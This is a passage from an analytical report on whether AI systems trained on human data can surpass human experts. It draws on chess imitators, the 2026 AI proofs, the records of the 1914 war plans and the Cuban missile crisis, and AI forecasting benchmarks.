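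To predict which mistake a particular person will make, a network may have to represent both the problem and the person. The chess model Maia-2 does something like this on a small scale. When it imitates weak players, it still detects threats that it predicts they will miss.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* applies the argument to the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets without knowing the laws of their motion. An AI trained on texts up to 1601 would predict his notes on Mars better if it learned how planets move. If so, Silver and Sutton's imitator from an earlier century would not have to share all of that century's beliefs, at least on subjects where people had written down careful measurements.

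Critics have replied that a training objective that rewards an ability doesn't ensure that a network will acquire it. No language model will learn to factor enormous numbers in a single pass just because the internet contains lists of them, and memorizing such lists may be easier for a network. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* acknowledges a related problem: models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. The essay claims only that a model could in principle surpass people by predicting them.

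Another reply is that predicting people may not be the harder task. Human brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would require understanding everything that affects what a person sees and hears. Neither task limits the predictor to human-level ability. What a person or a network achieves depends on how close it comes to perfect prediction, which the argument does not cover.

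The most important reply for imitation is that a perfect predictor of human text would still produce human-level text. Producing a brilliant plan would be a prediction error unless people had written one in the same situation. The predictor would use its extra ability to work out what an ordinary person would say. Training that rewards results could put this hidden ability to use, and perhaps a carefully chosen prompt could too, such as Cunningham's unfinished sentence about Venus. But Maia-2 is again a reason for caution, because the strong moves that researchers recovered from its weak play were ones it already finds at its highest rating.

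Some critics also doubt that a predictor could sustain a long piece of work, because its errors could compound in the way Ross and Bagnell analysed. One false statement about a chess game, for example, can lead to others. The objection is weaker against a model that checks its work, because such a model can recover from mistakes, as people do.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* also cites AlphaGo as direct evidence that a student can surpass its masters. But AlphaGo is a poor example of imitation achieving this, because after its imitation stage it was probably weaker than the amateurs it learned from.

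### Could an imitator learn how to learn?

According to a more recent argument, from March 2026, imitation cannot reproduce the way people acquire new skills and ideas over years. Suppose a network learned to predict every move AlphaZero made in its first million games of self-play, in order, as it improved from random play. If the network's weights were then frozen and it continued the sequence, by this argument it might play about as well as AlphaZero did at the end of the record, but it would not keep improving as AlphaZero did.

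AlphaZero changed its weights again and again, and each change built on earlier ones. A frozen network would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes within a fixed number of layers. With unlimited computing power, an ideal learner could work out AlphaZero's learning method from the record and run it, but training a real network searches a far narrower range of explanations. The same limit would apply to a model that imitates people. It could write like someone who has spent a month studying a subject, but could not reproduce the decades of learning through which people create a new subject.

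On this view, giving the model notes or more text to read would not help much. A Stone Age adult with a library of engineering textbooks could not design a laser, because every page would depend on ideas from other pages that he could not understand either. He would first have to learn, which would change his brain, whereas a frozen model's weights stay the same whatever it reads. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that researchers largely treat continual learning as managing the model's context, the text it can currently read.

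Critics answer that a model which writes as it thinks can make many passes through its layers. If a network has 100 layers and writes 1,000 words, it can perform 100,000 steps in sequence. It could explain a new idea to itself in terms it already understands and use that explanation later. Supporters of the argument respond that each new word still has to come from a single pass over text the network may not understand. Neither side has settled how much a well-chosen explanation can make up for that limit.

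Other critics think the argument applies to today's networks, not to imitation in general. A network with a large internal memory that it updates as it reads might be able to run a learning method it had picked up by imitation. In some experiments, networks trained on the histories of other learners seem to improve at new tasks, but critics of that work doubt that the networks learned how to learn rather than what their teachers had found out. A useful test would be to end the teacher's record halfway through its training and see whether the student ends up playing better than anything in the record.

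Learning may not need to go so deep to be useful. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better memory and use of long contexts will make an everyday form of continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suspects that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". It also reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026. But such a solution might well involve updating the weights, and then it would not contradict the argument about frozen imitators.

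### What the proofs of 2026 can show

In 2026, AI systems that had learned from human text proved results that no human had known. The evidence suggests that the systems also had other relevant training, so the proofs don't establish that imitation alone can produce new knowledge.

An OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 of 42 points. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model. *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) reports that the company used the same description for the model that disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and reinforcement learning is the technology behind them, according to The Decoder. Mathematics suits this training because, as TechSpot explains, a proof either passes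 a check or fails it, so a system can learn from repeated attempts.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. According to its provenance statement, an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens (pieces of words) and no human input. This shows how little help the model had with this problem, but the statement does not describe the model's training, so we cannot tell from it how much of the model's ability came from imitation.

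These systems also did far more work on each problem than a plain chess imitator, which processes each position once. The fourteen million tokens used for one algorithm are roughly ten million words, or a hundred long books. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI directed 10,000 AI agents at the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Allie, the imitator that plays much better when it searches, is closer to these systems than a plain imitator is.

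The proofs show that learning from human text at the start does not permanently limit what a system can do. They are strong evidence against the view that a language model can only repeat what people have written. They are consistent with the view of Silver and Sutton, who expected systems to make discoveries once they could learn from attempts and their results. They would refute the argument about frozen imitators only if the systems relied on imitation alone and developed lasting new concepts without any change to their weights.

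It is also hard to tell how much the proofs depend on new ideas and how much on new combinations of old ones. OpenAI said its work on the Erdős conjecture showed a system combining ideas from distant areas, as BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes* reports. That sounds like composition in which the system itself found which ideas to combine, a step that Abreu and colleagues' experiment left out. When OpenAI and the company Harmonic reported solving a different Erdős problem in January, some mathematicians thought the solution resembled earlier human work, according to TechSpot.

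The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the results and the hardest to examine. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. Alpöge also attempted a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it unreadable (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The checkers establish that the theorem is true, but nobody can yet say which ideas in the proof are new.

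An earlier AI proof, of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is a better place to look for new ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the proof and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". But even a proof with new ideas would not show which part of the model's training produced them. To find out, a laboratory could test one model before and after its reinforcement learning, giving both versions the same unsolved problems, number of tokens and proof checker. If the version that had only imitated people also found new proofs, that would be much better evidence that imitation can produce new knowledge than any result so far.

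## Do the records of war and diplomacy allow mistakes to be averaged out?

Averaging could remove some of the mistakes of strategists and diplomats, especially lapses due to haste or tiredness, but it would preserve any mistaken belief that most of them shared. There is also far less to average than in chess. Political scientists have listed 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, while the Lichess database that Zhang and colleagues used holds about a billion games from ten months. Text models have an advantage over the chess imitators because they also learn from what memoirists, historians and rival strategists wrote about each decision afterwards.

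### How much strategic history is there?

A vote needs many decisions made in comparable situations. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* lists 512 crises and 1,131 crisis actors, where a crisis actor is one state's involvement in one crisis. The Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816* (2010) counts 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. The same project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers occasions when one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, of which there are over 2,400 according to the Wikipedia entry *Militarized interstate dispute*.

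Those lists mostly describe whole episodes, while an imitator needs the separate decisions within them. Leng (2006), in *Behavioral Correlates of War, 1816-1979*, recorded what states did action by action, but for only 45 crises. Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing ICBe*, extracted 18,783 events sentence by sentence from written accounts of 471 crises.

| Record | Years | What it contains |
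|---|---|---|
| Lichess games used by Zhang and colleagues | 2023 | About 1 billion games |
| International Crisis Behavior Project | 1918–2021 | 512 crises |
| Correlates of War Project, disputes | 1816–2014 | Over 2,400 disputes |
| Correlates of War Project, wars between states | 1816–2007 | 95 wars |
| Leng | 1816–1979 | 45 crises, action by action |
| Douglass and colleagues | 1918–2017 | 18,783 events in 471 crises |

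A chess game with 40 moves per side contains 80 decisions, so 18,783 events correspond to about 235 games. Even that figure is too high, because the events include what leaders thought and said as well as what they did.

### What would make two crises alike?

Most chess positions after the opening are new too, but chess models handle them by treating positions with similar features alike. This works because the rules never change and a pinned rook has much the same effect in many different games.

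Crises would need features that carry over in the same way. Douglass and colleagues propose a set borrowed from chess. They describe every crisis in terms of players (such as states and rebel groups), pieces (such as military forces) and behaviours (things thought, said or done), with 472 actors and 117 behaviours. This makes it possible to look for similar crises, but there are too few crises to match on many features at once. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the opponent has nuclear weapons, distinguish 1,024 kinds of crisis, twice the number of crises on record.

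A language model could draw on more than those 512 crises. Its training data also includes accounts of strikes, lawsuits and family quarrels, in which people also bluff, set deadlines and look for a way to back down without humiliation. These might well help it recognise which crises are alike. But a chess network learns which positions are alike by being corrected against billions of recorded moves, and there is no record of crises close to that size.

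Human strategists have often chosen their comparisons badly. Cosson writes that French army leaders based their renewed doctrine on the Napoleonic and Prussian wars (*Pre-war Military Planning (France)*, 2014). Napoleon's infantry faced muskets that fired two or three times a minute, while a machine gun in 1914 fired hundreds of rounds a minute.

During the Cuban missile crisis, bombing Cuba without warning reminded some of President Kennedy's advisers of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which counted against an air strike. Others compared trading missiles with the Soviet Union to the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France gave way to Hitler, and this counted against a concession. If past cases are combined by a vote, the result depends on which cases are included.

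### Do the records show what the decision-makers faced?

The moves of a chess game are enough to reconstruct everything on the board, but for history, Douglass and colleagues write, there is "no genuine ground truth about what occurred, only surviving texts about it". People who read the same text also disagree about what happened in it. When one of their student coders labelled a sentence, the others chose the same label 31% of the time. Expert coders agreed 65% of the time, and agreement reached 73% only after a screening step that discarded labels with too little support.

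Basic facts about wars are also in dispute. Reiter, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, re-examined the 95 wars on the Correlates of War list. They found that more than 30% needed a revision to at least one key entry: whether the war took place, who took part, who started it or who won. Gibler and Miller (2024), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014*, report correcting thousands of errors in existing data on conflicts between states. An offline learner that relied on recorded results would sometimes learn from a record that names the wrong winner.

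The two sides may not even agree that they are in a crisis. The International Crisis Behavior Project distributes a list of 109 crises between 1918 and 1994 in which one state believed it was in a crisis and its adversary did not. A document that looks like a decision may also have been written for another purpose. Most accounts treat a 1906 memorandum by Alfred von Schlieffen as the basis of Germany's 1914 war plan, but the historian Terence Zuber argues that Schlieffen wrote it to make the case for a much larger army.

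The secret recordings of President Kennedy's advisers in 1962 are about as good as such records get. Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, note that only the president and possibly his brother Robert, the attorney general, knew about the tapes. Sheldon Stern was the first person outside the group to hear them. He recalls in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* that he had assumed Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, was basically accurate, but began to doubt it as soon as he heard the first meeting. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory*, Stern rejects the memoir's portrayal of Robert Kennedy as a dove. On the tapes, Robert Kennedy was a consistent hardliner who preferred air strikes to a blockade.

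This affects any method that estimates which advisers were reliable. A model trained on the memoir would attribute other people's caution to Robert Kennedy.

### 1914: a vote for the shared mistake

Better records would not have helped in 1914, because the strategists of the time mostly made the same mistake. Van Evera (1984) finds in *The Cult of the Offensive* that every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine between 1892 and 1913. In those decades, repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways were making defence stronger. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, declared in 1912 that his army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". The British general R.C.B. Haking thought the offensive would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens". Marril (2014) says in *L’offensive à outrance* that all the great military powers shared the doctrine of the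 all-out offensive.

*The Men Who Brought the Doctrine of the Offensive à Outrance* (Sanders, 2026) describes intelligent and experienced French officers who studied past wars, debated the options and reached their doctrine in near consensus. This is roughly how one would want a crowd of experts to decide, but the officers still agreed on the wrong answer.

This was partly because the armies watched one another. In 1909 Russia's war minister observed that his country's enemies were preparing rapid and decisive blows, and concluded that Russia must do the same. Some Belgian officers adopted French ideas and proposed that Belgium should attack too. The armies' errors were so closely correlated that averaging across half a dozen general staffs would be little better than relying on one.

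Some of the mistaken reasoning was mathematical. The French general Ferdinand Foch imagined 2,000 men attacking 1,000, with each man firing once a minute. The attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the attackers' lead grows to 10,000, so Foch concluded that better firearms favour the attack. His calculation assumes that a man in a trench is as easy to hit as a man running towards it. If cover instead makes defenders ten times harder to hit, the attackers' 2,000 bullets at the slow rate are only as effective as 200, against the defenders' 1,000, and the defenders lead by 800. At the fast rate their lead grows to 8,000, so by Foch's own method better firearms favour the defence.

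In 1911 France's Supreme War Council voted on a related question. General Victor Michel, who would have commanded the army in a war, predicted that year that the main German attack would come through Belgium. He wanted to place most of his forces along the Belgian border, which would require reserve soldiers to fight alongside the regular regiments from the start. The council unanimously rejected his proposals for the reserves on 19 July, according to the French official history, which a contributor to the Great War Forum translates in *French Army Corps in 1911*. Within days the war minister had replaced him with Joffre. In August 1914 the Germans came through Belgium, with reserve units among their leading forces.

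Cosson points out that offensive theories were always disputed in France, where Philippe Pétain, then a colonel, held more pragmatic views. France also had diplomatic reasons to attack, since it could not enter Belgium first without risking British support, and it wanted to strike Germany at the same time as Russia did. Theatrum Belli's *Août 1914*, drawing on the papers of General de Castelnau, argues that blaming the defeats of August 1914 on the doctrine is far too simple. Still, the dissenters were few, and a vote would have gone against them.

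Other parts of the record contained the right answer. Van Evera lists four wars between 1861 and 1905 that had demonstrated the power of the new defensive weapons. Ivan Bloch, a theorist of future war, had forecast "a catastrophe which would destroy all existing political organisations", as 1914-1918-Online's *Imagined War* recounts. Even Friedrich von Bernhardi, a popular German advocate of attack, conceded that defence was the stronger form of fighting on the battlefield, though he insisted that attack was better in war as a whole. A learner that imitated the generals would have attacked, whereas one that gave more weight to the results of recent battles than to the generals' opinions might have reached a better conclusion.

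### 1962: a group that changed its mind

Kennedy's advisers started with more varied opinions. After American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, the president gathered them as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, known as ExComm. At its first meetings, on 16 October, the group leaned towards an air strike. By 20 October more of its members favoured a naval blockade, which Kennedy chose.

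The group would therefore have voted to bomb Cuba on the first day, but four days later it voted to stop ships. The advisers had argued, and some had changed their minds. Independent errors cancelling out cannot explain the change, because the group had mostly the same members on both days. A model that imitated each adviser's opening opinion would have recommended the air strike. A model that learned from the discussion might imitate the arguments that changed advisers' minds, much as the model of Abreu and colleagues did better when it wrote out the intermediate step.

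The end of the crisis is even harder to describe as a vote. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to withdraw his missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that it also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. According to the introduction to the *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, everyone in the group would have preferred an agreement without the appearance of a trade, although the president thought a trade would seem fair and reasonable. The settlement combined a public promise not to attack Cuba with a secret agreement to remove the Jupiters, as Macmillan's *Executive Committee Meeting Excerpts, October 27, 1962* explains.

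That settlement combined the concession one side of the argument wanted with the public firmness the other side wanted, so a simple choice between trading and refusing to trade could not have produced it. ExComm had also lost influence by then, as secret contacts with the Soviet side became more important, so even a complete recording of its meetings leaves out part of how the crisis ended.

### Can anyone recognise the best choice?

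A chess model can choose a better move than the most common one if ratings, results or an engine's evaluations point to it. In war and diplomacy, all three are weaker guides or are missing.

Leaders face too few crises for their results to be a reliable measure of their skill. Suppose a good strategist makes the right decision 60% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time. Over five crises, the poor strategist has a 32% chance of being right more often than wrong, and the good one has only a 68% chance. Over 101 crises, far more than any leader faces, the chances would be about 2% and 98%.

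A commander's reputation is not a reliable guide to his skill. Stewart (1967) argues in *Lanrezac, Joffre, and Plan XVII* that Joffre emerged from the First World War as a hero because of his indomitable will, although his strategic blindness was largely responsible for France's heavy losses in the first battles. A model that learned to imitate admired commanders would learn Joffre's strategic mistakes too.

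The records also show results only for the options that leaders chose. The blockade of Cuba ended without a war, which could mean that it was the best choice or that both sides were lucky. No engine can evaluate the air strike that Kennedy rejected, as a chess engine can evaluate a move that was not played. Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis* examines newly declassified documents and finds that they do not settle what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused to retreat.

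### Learning from critics as well as commanders

A model trained on text might still surpass past strategists, because criticism can partly substitute for Stockfish's evaluations. A historian who explains why an attack failed and what the general should have done instead is evaluating options that nobody tried. The chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues likewise played better when they learned the values of moves and not just which move Stockfish chose. Criticism is much less accurate than Stockfish's evaluations, but both cover more than the decision itself.

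Critics also write at different times, so their errors are less correlated. The generals of 1914 shared a faith in the offensive, but most historians writing in 1930, 1960 and 2000 did not. A belief that everyone held in one decade can be a minority view across all the text written about it. A modern model asked whether infantry should charge machine guns would presumably answer as the later historians do.

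Later writers can consult the other side's archives as well. In 1992 a former Soviet general revealed that Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Kennedy's advisers didn't know about the warheads when they discussed invading. A model that has read both sides' accounts can learn how often leaders underestimate what an opponent has hidden, and that lesson applies to new crises.

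A model also has the advantage of consistency. Goldberg's models beat the psychologists they imitated largely for this reason. Leaders in a crisis sleep little and decide quickly, so their lapses are probably larger than those of clinicians rating questionnaires at leisure. A model would apply the same knowledge throughout the crisis.

This argument is strong for past crises but weaker for the next one, because the criticism of that crisis does not exist yet. After 1918, for example, France's commanders concluded that attacks against modern firepower fail, and they prepared for a long defensive war. In 1940 Germany defeated them in six weeks with fast-moving armoured forces. A model trained on every critique of 1914 available in 1939 would probably have favoured defence too.

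### When the commentary is wrong too

People who write about a decision often have reasons to defend it. After the First World War, Sir Douglas Haig, who had commanded the British army in France, said that the war had confirmed the principles in the army's first official statement of doctrine, which he had helped to write. The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014) says that his reaction was not unusual.

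The first inside account of the Cuban missile crisis was misleading in a way that averaging could not correct. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) describes a December 1962 article in which two journalists close to Kennedy praised the president's nerve and accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of being the only adviser who wanted to trade American bases for Cuban ones. "Adlai wanted a Munich," one official told them. Kennedy had by then secretly agreed to give up the missiles in Turkey.

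Anyone who learned strategy from the public story of the Cuban missile crisis would have concluded that firmness works and that only appeasers make concessions. In another popular version, Robert Kennedy resolved the crisis by suggesting that the United States accept Khrushchev's first offer and ignore the second. Stern, writing for History News Network, disputes this version, citing the tapes. Such stories spread because later writers repeat them. Douglass and colleagues collected 2,020 documents about the crisis, but only a small number of people had witnessed the decisions, so the documents represent far fewer than 2,020 independent opinions.

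Declassification has since corrected much of this, though it took decades, and the training data for a model built today will include Stern as well as *Thirteen Days*. Douglass and colleagues note that the standard account of the Cuban crisis now includes once-secret details, while the account of the 2014 crisis over Crimea and eastern Ukraine rests mainly on public reporting. The commentary on recent crises is therefore the least corrected, even though those crises most resemble the next one in weapons and technology.

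Decisive ideas that most contemporaries rejected are the hardest case for imitation. Stevenson suggested a missile trade to Kennedy on 17 October, the second day of the crisis. According to Stern's account for History News Network, he was also the only participant in the thirteen days of discussions to raise Khrushchev's main argument, that the missiles were there to protect Cuba from an American invasion. If one adviser in 15 makes a proposal and the other 14 agree on something else, a model that copies them faithfully makes that proposal 7% of the time. At a sampling temperature of 0.5 it does so 0.5% of the time, and near 0 it almost never does.

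Raising the temperature would not solve this, because most ideas that nearly everyone rejects deserve to be rejected. By the time Kennedy chose the blockade, the advisers who still wanted to bomb Cuba were also in the minority. Even Michel, who foresaw the route of the German attack, underrated artillery. At the time, a model choosing between Stevenson's proposal and bombing would have had to judge whether Khrushchev really feared an invasion, and it could not have determined that from the number of advisers on each side or their reputations.

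## How do systems trained on text compare with people at forecasting and strategy?

The best AI systems now forecast world events about as accurately as the best human forecasters. No comparable evidence shows that systems trained on text make better strategic decisions than human experts. The forecasting systems also search the news, reason at length and combine several models, so their success doesn't show that imitation alone can match the experts. In a comparison that removed most of those aids, the average forecast of 15 language models was worse than answering 50% to every question.

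### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each question, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better:

Brier score = [(p₁ − y₁)² + … + (p_N − y_N)²] / N.

A chess imitator gains by always playing the move that 80% of players choose, but a forecaster loses by treating an 80% chance as a certainty. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gives a ceasefire an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of ten ceasefires and eight of them happen, the average score is 0.16. Answering 100% every time would have scored 0.20.

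A model that has already read about an event's outcome can score well without forecasting. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) measured this effect with questions from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money. GPT-5.2 was right on 78% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended, but on only 51% of those that resolved later. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 70% and 44%.

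The two main tests of AI forecasting avoid this problem by asking about the future. ForecastBench uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when systems submit forecasts. In its spring 2026 tournament, the forecasting platform Metaculus opened each question to AI systems for an hour and a half and hid the human professionals' forecasts from them. Both tests score forecasts against actual outcomes rather than against human forecasts.

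### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In its first study, on a sample of 200 questions, the superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, still trailed the superforecasters, but a system exactly as accurate as them would trail by at least that much 41% of the time by chance. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

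The company Lightning Rod reported in July that the superforecasters still ranked first on the benchmark, with 69.3, and that its own model ranked fourth, with 67.7. Epoch AI describes the benchmark's overall scale as running from 0% to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess.

ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions are generated by a program from databases and are about how figures such as share prices will change. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, so they are more like the questions a strategist faces. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and in July Cassi's system became the first to rank above them on market questions. The two kinds count equally in the overall score, although only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, compared with 521 of their dataset questions.

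Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI systems have matched superforecasters. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters forecast in a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment adds in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that with so many AI entries, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance.

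Early results on ForecastBench were unstable. According to *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company with a commercial interest in the answer, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March 2026, but three had slipped below them by April. At about that time, the best AI had a Brier score of 0.059 on market questions, compared with 0.039 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

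The human benchmark is the median of the superforecasters' predictions, so a system that reaches it has matched the group's combined judgment, which is usually better than a typical member's. Ordinary forecasters are easier to beat. In a comment on an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, a reader pointed out that nearly every leading model with access to tools already outperformed the public's median.

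Prediction platforms publish their current odds, so a system that searches the web could start from those odds and adjust them slightly. Its score on market questions would then partly reflect the skill of the people who set the odds.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. It chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions can't put a bot on the team. For each question, the bots' score is

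100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave it 78% and the professionals 80%, the bots score −2.5. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for six seasons. The last column converts each into the typical difference between the two teams' probabilities for what happened.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability compared with the professionals' |
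|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The professionals' lead over the bots in summer 2026 was so small that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. Still, when Wilson ranked people and bots together, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

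*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring tournament, in which the professionals and the bots worked under different conditions. The professionals had three days per question and could confer. They did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions but finished only slightly ahead, because the bots often won by larger margins. Under this scoring rule, a few serious misjudgments can erase most of a careful group's lead.

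Bots have also done well in tournaments where they compete directly with the public. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

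A single tournament is weak evidence of who forecasts better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that, over 50 questions, a forecaster with a good deal of random error in their predictions would beat a perfect one 24% of the time. ForecastBench and several Metaculus tournaments agree, which is more convincing than any single ranking. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. He estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems.

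### Does averaging several models help?

Averaging a few good models usually helps, but adding many more does not. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, a poor result even by 2024 standards.

Larger teams include weaker bots, and their members' forecasts are not all independent. In a survey after the spring tournament, the ten most successful respondents outside Metaculus all said they used one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models in their final forecasts, and nine used the same one, GPT-5.4. Bots built on the same model are likely to share its misconceptions, so a team of a hundred may forecast barely better than a team of ten. The maker of one bot added xAI's Grok because its errors were less like those of the other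 models.

Douven looked more closely at combining different models, using forecasts from 15 of them on 254 Manifold questions. The models ranged from small ones that run on a personal computer to the large commercial ones of early 2026. The table gives Brier scores for the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 |
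| Average of the 15 models | 0.313 |
| Neural network trained to combine them | 0.264 |
| Answering 50% every time | 0.250 |
| Formula using only two of the models | 0.243 |
| Weights learned from earlier questions | 0.241 |

The learned weights did best, and Douven attributes this to differences between the models' errors. A model's weight depended much more on how independent its errors were than on its accuracy. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

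However, most of the improvement in the Brier score could have come just from moving forecasts closer to 50%. Replacing the average with a constant 50% would have produced seven eighths of the gain. The two-model formula converts the difference between the models' probabilities into a forecast between 27% and 73%. The learned weights still added some information. For a random pair of one true and one false statement, the weighted forecast was higher for the true one 63% of the time, while the plain average did no better than chance.

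An earlier study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, which Douven discusses, was more favourable to simple averaging. The median forecast of 12 language models did not differ significantly in accuracy from the median forecast of 925 people in a forecasting tournament. But with only 31 questions, the study could have missed a sizeable difference. Most of the people were volunteers without special expertise, so the result doesn't show how the models compare with superforecasters.

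None of these studies measures how much of the models' shared error comes from shared training data. Models can also get the same question wrong because it is hard or because the event surprised everyone. To separate these causes, researchers could train otherwise identical models on different collections of text and compare their errors on the same questions.

### How much of this is imitation?

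Current models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, so none of the scores above measures imitation alone. The best forecasting systems also add many steps around the model. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters the results and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final answer.

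Metaculus ran eight models in two versions each, with the same prompt but different amounts of reasoning, and the version with more reasoning scored higher all eight times. With GPT-5.1, for example, extra reasoning raised the average score against other bots from 4.6 to 11.3. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander's July 2026 essay, cites an estimate that the software around a model improves its forecasts as much as about nine months of progress in the model itself.

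Douven's experiment comes closer to testing what models have learned from text. The models could not search the internet and were instructed to think only briefly. On the 208 questions in the main set, every model scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.347, while the Manifold traders' odds from September 2024, when the model's training data ended, scored 0.204 on the same questions.

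This suggests that text about the past, without search or long reasoning, is a poor basis for forecasting particular events. It doesn't show that imitation caused the poor forecasts, because Douven's models presumably had some training beyond imitation. Many of the questions also depended on news from after the models' data ended, which no training method could make up for. As with the mathematical proofs, comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning would give better evidence, but none of these studies did that.

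### Chess as a check

Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at chess. OpenAI released this language model in 2023, before the company trained models to reason at length, so it comes closer to imitating text than the reasoning models that followed. It earned a rating of 1755 against other programs on Lichess, higher than the small text-only chess models described earlier but more than 500 points below the network that learned from Stockfish. The internet contains many games by masters, so the model almost certainly played worse than the best players it learned from.

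Later general models are not necessarily better at chess. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a blog post by jonathan (2026), cites the public ranking chessbench.ai, which in July 2026 rated the best of them, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1149. This rating and the older model's 1755 come from different tests, so the difference may be misleading, and newer models may already play better. The post also suggests that the play is weak because models lose track of the pieces, which seems likely. Claude Opus made legal moves 73% of the time when given a list of them, compared with 8% without the list. A model with this problem will gain little from having read good chess advice.

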